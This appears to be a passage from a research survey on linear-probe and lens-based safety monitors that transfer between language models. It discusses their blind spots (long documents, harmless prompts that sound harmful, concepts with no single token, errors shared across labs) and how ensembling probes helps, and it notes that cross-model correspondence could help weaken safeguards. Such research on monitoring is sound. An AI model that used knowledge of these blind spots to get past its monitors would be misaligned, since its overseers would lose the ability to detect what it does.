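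Several weaknesses in these experiments carried over between models. Alpman and Altun's probes were trained on short prompts, and on documents of about 4,000 tokens, AUROC fell to 0.72–0.76 for the translated versions and 0.77 for the native ones. Harmless prompts that sound harmful were also a weak point for the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Refitting doesn't remove blind spots that come from the method. The J-lens will miss ideas for which a model has no single token, however often researchers refit it, and if every laboratory used it, they would all miss many of the same ideas. Armstrong and colleagues add that the correspondence between models can help people weaken safeguards, though anyone with the necessary access could do so without it.

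Combining probes from several model families reduces some of these errors. Alpman and Altun averaged translated probes from every family except the receiving model's own, which closed 38 to 46% of the remaining gap to the native probe on three of their four main tasks. Adding a second family helped more than adding a third. Averaging cancels errors that differ between source models, but probes trained on the same labeled examples will share any errors caused by gaps in those examples. A different kind of monitor, such as one that reads the model's written output, is more likely to catch what they all miss.
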